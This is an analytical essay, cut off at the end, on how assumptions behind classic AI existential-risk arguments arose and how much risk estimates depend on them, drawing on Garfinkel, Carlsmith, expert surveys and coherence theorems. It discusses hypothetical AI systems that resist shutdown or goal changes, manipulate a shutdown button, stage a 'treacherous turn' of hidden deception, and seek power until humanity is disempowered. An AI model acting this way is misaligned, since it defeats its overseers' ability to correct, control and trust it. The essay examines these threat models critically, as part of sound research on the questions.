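Bostrom's early account of the singleton, in the 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?*, was not mainly about AI. He counted even a democratic world government as a singleton, and he thought some kind of singleton would probably form eventually. He reasoned that people had organised themselves on an ever larger scale, from bands to states to international bodies, and that new surveillance and communication technology could help a single authority stay in power. He did not assume a singleton would be bad, since it could prevent arms races and wars.

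*Superintelligence* argued that a singleton was more likely if takeoff was fast. Bostrom observed that in past technology races the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. A lead of that size would be decisive if takeoff lasted days, but if it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. Without fast takeoff, this argument gives little reason to expect a singleton. The 2006 argument about ever larger political units could still support that expectation, but it does not suggest that the eventual ruler would be a machine with bad aims.

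Hanson had already used competition between firms to think about the size of a lead. The best firm finishes far ahead if past wins make future wins easier, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if whoever grabs a resource first can easily hold it. The gap narrows if firms can copy one another or need one another's products. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than the earliest forms of life because information had come to leak much more easily, and he found this encouraging. Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's factors and added some that favored a larger lead. For instance, an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

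### The utility maximiser

The idea of AI as a utility maximiser came from outside the community. Economists and decision theorists had long used expected utility to describe rational choice. Burden writes that when people worried about AI turned to decision theory in the 2000s, they mirrored a trend across AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. Deference to Yudkowsky and Bostrom therefore cannot fully explain why people held this assumption, because they would have met much the same model in an ordinary course on AI.

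In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems that fit this model would develop certain "drives" unless their designers counteracted them, an idea that Bostrom later developed into instrumental convergence. He reasoned that a system would protect itself because it could not achieve its goal if it were destroyed, and would resist being given a new goal because it would then achieve less of its current one. It would also usually benefit from gaining resources and improving itself. Omohundro expected such systems to become more like ideal maximisers over time, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources and would want to fix the inconsistency.

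People could use the model to prove results as well as tell stories. Burden describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI assigns too little utility to being switched off, it resists. If it assigns too much, it tries to make people press the button. If its designers balance the two so that it is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome falls short of the best. The result doesn't depend on fast takeoff, and readers can check the reasoning themselves, but it applies only to systems that resemble the model.

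The resemblance was easier to take for granted when people expected programmers to write an AI's goal into it by hand. From 2012, neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples or rewards, became the dominant approach. Burden points out that much of machine learning still involves maximising expected reward or minimising expected error, but that people have human-level intelligence without obviously maximising anything. Whether more capable systems would have to become maximisers is a mathematical question that people can examine regardless of the assumption's history.

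### How far people inherited them

By 2014 there were arguments for the assumptions, but it is unclear how many people believed the assumptions because of those arguments. Garfinkel says that many people he knows took up the issue through *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's essays. This does not show whether they checked the reasoning.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel recalled that around 2017, members of the movement who focused on the long-term future thought the risk was very high, expected advanced AI to arrive soon and suddenly, and considered all the existing criticisms weak. Some wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning was worth starting, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. Over the next three years, belief in sudden progress declined.

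Garfinkel doubted that new evidence could fully explain the change. Much of the change seemed to come from arguments for gradual progress, including a 2018 post by Christiano that he thought someone could have written in the mid-2000s. Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had published good criticisms more than a decade earlier. The rise of machine learning could not explain the change either, because machine learning had largely replaced the older approach by the time *Superintelligence* came out. Even if the newer, calmer views were mistaken, he reasoned, something had still gone wrong, only more recently. He suspected that people had deferred too much to one another and had underestimated how uncertain the prominent members were. He was still confused about the cause, and said his memory might be exaggerated.

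Another participant in the thread remembered things differently. In this account, the main positions of 2020 were already visible by mid-2016, and by the summer of 2017 staff at leading organisations were saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Most people who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one, but the community's membership had changed, according to the participant, as younger people with machine learning backgrounds joined and tended to agree with Christiano.

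Rohin Shah, one of the newcomers whom this participant had named, replied that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He also corrected the participant's explanation, saying that he and the others had come from other areas, not from machine learning. He suspected that they had moved into machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. The participant accepted the correction for those cases. Anyone making an origin-based argument can make the same mistake, because a belief and a professional background can go together when the belief came first.

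If individuals dropped fast takeoff after hearing a better argument, they had held it too firmly but could still respond to reasons. If newcomers outnumbered them, the change is no evidence that anyone was persuaded. Nobody in the thread had survey data to show which happened, so the evidence consists of a few people's memories of their own circles.

Both sides did agree that people had deferred too much. The participant who disputed the rest recalled people in 2016 and 2017 poring over brief, cryptic remarks that had reached them third-hand from some supposed authority. A rumour spread that "people at OpenAI" expected advanced AI soon, though it was unclear who these people were or how soon they meant. The participant thought a short course in machine learning would usually have been a better use of everyone's time. This account of deference is the kind of independent evidence Vavova asks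 for.

The criticism that assumptions were inherited may apply more to many supporters than to the specialists. Garfinkel said that the established safety researchers he knew mostly agreed with him about the problems in the classic arguments and had moved on to different arguments, though he warned that these researchers were not a random sample. He thought the older picture was more prominent outside that core group, where it still influenced careers and priorities.

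People may also have inherited cruder assumptions than the texts contain. Bostrom allowed for takeoffs lasting months or years and for singletons made of people, and Vinge allowed for superhuman intelligence without a stand-alone AI. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the 2008 debate. This does not show that Garfinkel made them up, because an argument can circulate in a community without appearing in its best-known books. But refuting the popular version of an argument does not necessarily refute Bostrom's.

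### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

How much the deference matters depends partly on how reliable the people others deferred to were. In 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to write as though misaligned AI were virtually certain to kill everyone, Garfinkel published a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute also announced a new programming language, Flare, which it said would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel's list also included Yudkowsky's claims about takeoff from his debates with Hanson. Garfinkel also objected that Yudkowsky had put the chance of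 doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, when the arguments still had important gaps.

Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent years on the subject. He did not conclude that Yudkowsky was wrong about AI. He called his own examples cherry-picked and admitted that he had not read some of the works in full. Because such a list leaves out successes, it can show that someone has made dramatic mistakes but not how often. Even so, the nanotechnology prediction is more telling than a random error would be, because it has the same form as Yudkowsky's later prediction about AI: a new technology will arrive suddenly and kill everyone by default.

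One researcher objected in the comments that people who do original work tend to have mixed records. The researcher argued that most people with spotless records have never made a large claim, and that few of them would have seen the problem of AI risk as early as Yudkowsky did. On this view, deference should mainly help people decide which ideas to take seriously, and the accuracy of the thinker's probabilities matters less. The researcher also thought it significant that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel replied that unusual originality does not make a thinker's probabilities unusually trustworthy, and that the community now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5 per cent or 99.

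On the size of the risk, Garfinkel has the stronger argument in that exchange. Someone can be early to notice a danger either because they are perceptive or because they draw strong conclusions from thin evidence. The community's movement towards Yudkowsky's views is also weak support for them if deference to him helped cause it. But Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's bad predictions against his years of thinking about the subject, so Garfinkel's main claim about how much to defer to him lacked sufficient support.

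Another reply was that the classic argument works about equally well whether takeoff lasts a week or a year, and that the situation would look very different only if AI spent five years or more at around human level. If that is right, Yudkowsky's overconfidence about takeoff in a matter of days weakens the core claim less than the list suggests.

Yudkowsky's record is relevant only to beliefs that people hold because he said so, and to steps in an argument that rest on his intuition. It is not evidence about whether an AI with a goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

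### Critics from outside

Two other critics, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traced the pursuit of human-level AI, and the talk of existential risk around it, to a group of movements they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres link these movements through shared ideas and people, and trace their roots to twentieth-century eugenics. This intellectual history can explain why some people found certain questions exciting, but it explains their belief in catastrophe less well, because the same background produced Kurzweil's optimism.

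Money may have helped the ideas spread. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. They argue that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, suits technology companies because it draws attention to risks that do not threaten current profits. Funding on this scale gives young researchers a reason to enter the field and perhaps to accept its premises. But the money came years after the founding texts, so it can help explain why the assumptions lasted but not why Good or Vinge first proposed them.

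In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might get career advice from the same network that publishes the forecasts and judges the prizes. An untested assumption could survive this way, but so could a well-tested one, since most academic fields also train their own recruits and reward work that other members admire. To tell the two apart, one would need to know whether people who challenged fast takeoff lost jobs, money or respect. Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments at length while he worked at Bostrom's institute, which suggests that at least some did not.

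The most systematic of these studies, by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), covers the academic literature. They searched two large databases of scholarly publications in September 2024 and found 233 entries on existential risk and AI. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit left 81, and at least two of the three authors read each one. They found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative growth models and calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They also found little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Many papers compared AI with people in misleading ways. A considerable share linked the loss of human control to AI becoming conscious or self-aware, and one predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality.

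These findings are a fair reason to distrust much of that literature, but the study had no comparison group, such as papers on pandemics or the benefits of AI, to show whether that literature is worse than other writing about the future. The findings are less relevant to the three assumptions, because Bareis and colleagues deliberately left out blogs, books and commentaries, where most of this debate has taken place. Their sample therefore excludes *Superintelligence* and the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The emphasis on consciousness also suggests that many of the 81 papers did not get their ideas from those texts. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does not need to be aware of anything, and Omohundro's drives follow from having a goal, whether or not the system feels anything.

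## How much of the risk estimate rests on each assumption

When people stop believing in fast takeoff, their estimate of the risk may fall sharply or hardly change, depending on how likely they thought catastrophe was without one. Anyone who states a few probabilities can calculate the change with simple arithmetic, and surveys give some idea of which probabilities people hold.

### What the sudden jump supported

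As Adamczewski read *Superintelligence*, the argument used a sudden jump in capability to support three other claims:

- One AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, whereas gradual progress would leave its rivals only slightly behind.
- People get no second chance. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, which is impossible if the first AI capable of a serious failure can also take over the world.
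- Nobody detects the AI's deception in time. Bostrom feared a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. With gradual progress, weaker AIs would presumably try this earlier, do it badly and get caught.

These claims supported the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. Someone who gives up the jump therefore has to reconsider all three, and may end up much more optimistic. Rohin Shah, in a conversation summarised in *Why AI risk might be solved*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, said he was optimistic mainly because people would see problems in advance and solve them, since nobody wants to build a misaligned AI. He thought the likely point of disagreement was whether researchers would solve the problems or apply quick fixes that stop working on more capable systems. Pessimists can add that a company may notice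 a fault and keep selling the system because it works well enough.

Adamczewski found that arguments that didn't assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities were generally less detailed. Christiano and Katja Grace worried about misalignment even without a jump. Others worried about misuse of AI or war between great powers, but these would rarely do permanent damage on the scale of extinction. So in 2019 the case for catastrophe after a sudden jump had been argued at book length, while the case for catastrophe without one was mostly in blog posts.

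### Dropping a detail, losing its support, finding it false

Let C stand for an existential catastrophe caused by AI and F for a fast takeoff. The probability of C is then

P(C) = P(F) × P(C | F) + P(not F) × P(C | not F)

where P(C | F) is the probability of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and P(C | not F) the probability if it isn't. Suppose Maya gives fast takeoff a probability of 0.6, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4 with a fast takeoff and 0.1 without one. Her total is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28.

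Maya could drop fast takeoff from her story without changing her mind about anything. She gives "AI will take off fast and cause a catastrophe" a probability of 0.24, and she would still give "AI will cause a catastrophe" a probability of 0.28.

She might also find that she believed in fast takeoff mainly because her friends did, and that her other evidence justifies a probability of only 0.1. Her total risk estimate would then fall by more than half, to 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, though she would still think there is a serious chance of catastrophe.

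Finally, she could learn that fast takeoff is impossible. P(F) is then zero, and her total falls to 0.10.

People who defend the core claim sometimes respond to arguments against fast takeoff by pointing out that the core claim doesn't mention takeoff. They are right, and the claim could be true without a fast takeoff, but those arguments may still make it less probable.

How far the estimate falls depends on the gap between the two conditional probabilities. This is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

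P(C) = P(C | not F) + P(F) × [P(C | F) − P(C | not F)]

Maya's gap is 0.3. Her colleague Tom starts with the same total of 0.28 and the same 0.6 chance of fast takeoff, but he puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 with a fast takeoff and 0.25 without one. When he cuts P(F) to 0.1, his total falls only to 0.255. Asking Maya and Tom how likely they thought catastrophe was would not have revealed this difference before they changed their minds, because both would have answered 0.28.

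The calculation also assumes that Maya's other numbers are sound. If she took P(C | not F) from the same friends, she has to reconsider that too. If her independent evidence supports only 0.02, her total is about 0.06. If it supports 0.2, her total is 0.22, and her friends had led her to underestimate the risk from a slow takeoff. She may also need to reconsider her figure of 0.4 for P(C | F).

She also can't repeat the exercise for each inherited assumption and add up the reductions, because the assumptions can depend on each other. Suppose she thinks a singleton has a 0.8 chance of forming after a fast takeoff and a 0.2 chance otherwise. When she lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.6 to 0.1, the probability of a singleton drops from 0.56 to 0.26 without any new argument about singletons. If she then lowers her risk estimate again because a singleton has become less likely, she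 counts part of the same change twice.

### Garfinkel's tenfold drop

After examining the classic arguments closely, Garfinkel lowered his own probability of safety failures on an existential scale roughly tenfold. He described the change in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He recorded the interview about a year before its release in July 2020, so he had revised his estimate by 2019.

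He compared the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with a flaw in it. Someone who finds the flaw may still see the intuition behind the proof and suspect that the theorem is true. A mathematician might be able to drop the faulty assumption, replace it or fill the gap, but until someone does, the proof doesn't establish the theorem. The comparison describes undercutting well, though a theorem is either proved or not, whereas a flawed argument about the future can still justify assigning some probability to its conclusion.

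If Maya ruled out fast takeoff, her estimate would fall from 0.28 to 0.10, a less than threefold drop. Ruling it out could cut someone's estimate tenfold only if they already thought catastrophe at least ten times less likely without a fast takeoff than overall. Anyone else whose estimate fell that far must also have changed their mind about how dangerous AI would be at a given takeoff speed.

Garfinkel had doubts of both kinds. In an earlier talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), he doubted that a single system would make a massive jump in capability. He also objected that designers in the classic scenario give a goal to an already capable system, whereas in machine learning they tend to give a system feedback while it is becoming capable. He questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn, since people have trained machines to recognise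 faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can write down exactly how to do either. His objections about goal-setting lower the estimated chance of catastrophe whether takeoff is fast or slow.

He was still worried after the revision. AI systems already fail in ways their designers didn't intend, and future systems will have far more power and responsibility, so their worst failures could be far more serious. He had also discussed the possibility that AI would make war more likely, or that early decisions about it would be irreversible. In the 2018 talk he still ranked work on AI safety and governance well above most other ways of improving the long-term future, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were doing it with very long-term effects in mind.

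One reply to Garfinkel is that the classic arguments were sound in the abstract but people applied them too literally. For example, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. This implies that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, but not that developers' actual methods are likely to produce one, as Carlsmith also noted in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* On this view, the early writers' only mistake was to treat a rough outline as the whole argument, and later writers filled it in, as happens in a young science.

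Garfinkel agreed that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence were correct as usually stated, but thought they were nowhere near enough to establish a high risk, although many presentations had treated them as nearly enough. He conceded less about takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both expected growth to become much faster, but disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. If it is unlikely to be sudden and localised, the classic argument had a mistaken premise as well as a gap between the two theses and a high risk. The reply therefore holds for the two abstract theses, but not for the high probability of catastrophe that people had inferred from them.

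### Carlsmith's six premises

To avoid relying on models of utility maximisation, Carlsmith considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. In April 2021 he gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

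1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65 per cent.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some of the systems people deploy do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65 per cent.
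5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's original figures for the rest gets 9.9 per cent.

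Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. So the calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling whether the risk is 3 or 12 per cent.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, but his probability depends partly on takeoff speed. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith expected early failures to provoke a response, such as product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, had led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. If AI research becomes automated and capabilities rise very quickly, these responses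 have less time to work. If slow progress halved the chance of premise 5, from 40 to 20 per cent, the total would also halve, to about 2.6 per cent.

His estimate isn't fully independent of the community either. He wrote that the people he talked to most about these issues, including friends and colleagues, were "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that he expected this to distort his thinking in ways that were hard to correct. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, but readers can do better by substituting their own numbers, since he set out each step and his reasons for it.

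### Does multiplying many steps understate the risk?

Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone breaks an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and ends up with a final estimate that is much too low. Carlsmith took the problem seriously and discussed three ways it could arise.

One difficulty in estimating the probability of a later step is imagining that the earlier steps have really happened. A commuter whose bus is late three mornings in ten might calculate 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 and conclude that the chance of three late buses in a row is 2.7 per cent. But if roadworks caused the first two delays, the chance of a third is far higher than 0.3. Similarly, if misaligned AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably failed at several things that would also have helped prevent something worse. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for premise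 5 should already reflect that, but he may not have adjusted enough.

People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to about 35 per cent, while ten at 99 per cent multiply to about 90 per cent. Someone who habitually says 90 per cent when the evidence justifies 99 will get a much lower estimate just by dividing the argument into more steps.

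The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith therefore regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. His figure also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI against one another.

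Carlsmith replied that using fewer steps can also mislead, because some events really do require many conditions and a single broad question can hide them. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. He also rewrote it in terms of things going well and got about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He admitted that these checks were weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

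He also had a doubt in the other direction, because his argument described "a very specific way things could go" and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. So we can't tell whether an estimate is too low from its having six steps. A critic who thinks it is too low has to say which premise should have a higher probability, given that the earlier ones are true, or which route to catastrophe the list leaves out.

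### What safety researchers expected to go wrong

In Maya's original estimate, fast takeoff accounted for 0.24 of the 0.28, or 86 per cent of the risk. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked for similar shares in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was to have happened in each of several ways.

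The survey's "Superintelligence" option was very close to the classic scenario. Two others came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In one, AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and in the other, many AIs learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically. The remaining options were war, deliberate misuse and "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 per cent, even though most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up. Respondents disagreed widely, and for each scenario at least one of them answered 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 6 (complete certainty).

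According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the survey, the median respondent put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent, with answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 per cent. If someone gave 10 per cent overall and assigned a tenth of that to the classic scenario, their estimate would depend little on that scenario, because ruling it out completely would still leave about 9 per cent.

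The risk estimate may depend rather more on fast takeoff. Very rapid progress could also make a war over AI more likely, or give people less time to notice that many AIs were seeking influence, so the share a respondent gave to the classic scenario doesn't include all the risk that fast takeoff adds. The sample also consisted of people who still worked on AI risk, so it would miss anyone who had left the field because they stopped believing in the classic scenario.

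Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the classic scenario since their first year in the field. This fits Garfinkel's memory that belief in sudden progress had declined, but Clarke and colleagues warned that some respondents may instead have come to think a different catastrophe would happen first, without finding fast takeoff any less plausible.

A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that its definition of catastrophe technically covered a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if one had been built. The survey's organisers said they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Some of the probability assigned to "war" may therefore have nothing to do with AI being dangerous.

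### What AI researchers in general expected

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much broader population. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and compares them with smaller surveys from 2016 and 2022. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives median answers.

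| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress two years later | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years later | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans two years later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years later | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The typical researcher thus considered a fast takeoff unlikely but possible, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already concluded from the 2016 answers. Typical researchers also gave extinction or something comparably bad a small but serious probability. Neither answer changed much in seven years, although ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, in which the median probability of an extremely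 bad outcome was lower, at 2 per cent.

These medians cannot show whether the worry depends on fast takeoff. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 per cent chance to AI becoming vastly better than humans within two years, and a 5 per cent chance to catastrophe. All of the risk could come from fast takeoff, if the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent with one and zero without, or the speed could make no difference, if the chance is 5 per cent either way. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people how likely catastrophe is with a fast takeoff and how likely it is without one, or at least check whether those who expect a fast takeoff also give higher odds of extinction.

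The answers also depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5 per cent. When they asked other respondents about the chance that *human inability to control* advanced AI would do so, the median was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but naming a specific cause seems to have raised the group's estimate.

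Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded. They thought their own respondents' training might reduce this effect. Only 15 per cent of the researchers they contacted took part, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster. The surveys are weak evidence about the size of the risk, though they are good evidence that many AI researchers take it seriously.

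They also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power, which Carlsmith's argument requires, was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. Some researchers may therefore give extinction a serious probability without accepting the main argument for it.

### Does concern follow belief in the classic scenario?

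More recent surveys suggest that the connection is weak. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, described the results of the group's 2024 survey as still to come, but others have studied smaller groups.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. If so, their worries are unlikely to come from detailed knowledge of Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments, though they may have picked up the popular version. It also means that experts who aren't worried have not always considered the arguments and rejected them.

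People who follow AI risk closely tend to give higher estimates of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* described a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, which is some reason to trust them about near-term progress. But the 2030 forecast is not evidence that they expected a fast takeoff, because high-level machine intelligence could arrive soon and then improve gradually.

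At a public event at Harvard, the median estimate of existential risk from AI before the talks was between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a median of 5 per cent from 2023, and attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, differences in the question, and two more years of AI progress. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from beliefs about takeoff.

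A figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is also easy to misread. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. This is a prediction about other people's opinions, but the institute initially presented it as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows.

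*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. It reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. Many considered the automation of AI research the field's most urgent risk, but they disagreed about whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Someone can worry about automation without expecting an explosion, for instance because people would understand less of how the next system was built. But someone who gives an explosion only a 10 per cent chance may still be worried mainly because of that possibility.

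## Mathematical arguments about whether capable AI must maximise a utility function

The case for assuming that AI will maximise a utility function is partly mathematical, unlike most of the case for a fast takeoff. Attempts to prove that every sufficiently capable AI must do so start from a theorem about rational choice that economists have used since the 1940s.

### The theorem and the money pump

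John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery is any option with known probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of a holiday by the sea and a 30 per cent chance of staying at home. They set out four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
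- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same holds for other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble that nearly always gives X and otherwise Z is better than Y, and some gamble that nearly always gives Z and otherwise X is worse than Y.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. To find the numbers, we could give the seaside holiday 1 and staying at home 0. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to the mountains and a 70 per cent chance of the seaside holiday, otherwise staying at home, the mountains get 0.7. The agent must then prefer the mountains to a coin toss between the seaside and home, which is worth 0.5.

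The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, since its choices only have to fit the utility function. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to satisfy the axioms. People usually argue that it will by describing what can happen to an agent that violates them.

Suppose a stamp-collecting program prefers red to green, green to blue and blue to red, which violates transitivity, and will pay £1 to swap any stamp for one it prefers. It starts with the red stamp and £100. A dealer offers the blue stamp for the red one plus £1, then green for blue, then red for green, each for another £1. The program accepts every time and ends up with the red stamp and £97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, it has the red stamp and £1.

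Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument from money pumps to dangerous AI, which goes back to Omohundro, has four steps:

1. If an agent violates the axioms, a series of trades that it accepts willingly can leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not let this happen.
3. So a capable AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. An AI that maximises expected utility will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

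### Incomplete preferences that cost nothing

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, checked the theorems that AI safety writers had cited for the claim about losses and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

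Thornley focused on completeness. Someone may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have a "preferential gap", and their preferences are incomplete.

An agent with this gap can lose money. Suppose it owns the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers it the album for both, and it may accept, since it has no preference between them. The dealer then offers the egg alone for the album, and it may accept again, which leaves it a dollar poorer. But unlike the stamp program's preferences, this agent's never force it to accept. It could avoid the loss by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

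Thornley showed that this rule protects an agent from every money pump aimed at its incomplete preferences, and never makes it act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades it will be offered, and that it can plan backwards from the last one. The most careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either.

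One reply, which applies only to agents that don't follow the rule, is that a dealer can push an agent with preference gaps in whichever direction is profitable, because it won't object. A better reply is that the rule gradually makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it treats the album as better than the egg alone. But it does this only with options it has met, and two copies that met them in a different order could later make different choices.

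Continuity is also hard to defend with a money-pump argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites work on expected utility by the philosopher Adam Bales, who points out that nobody has found such a pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. That may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because each penny buys a little safety.

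### Whether a capable AI would avoid exploitation

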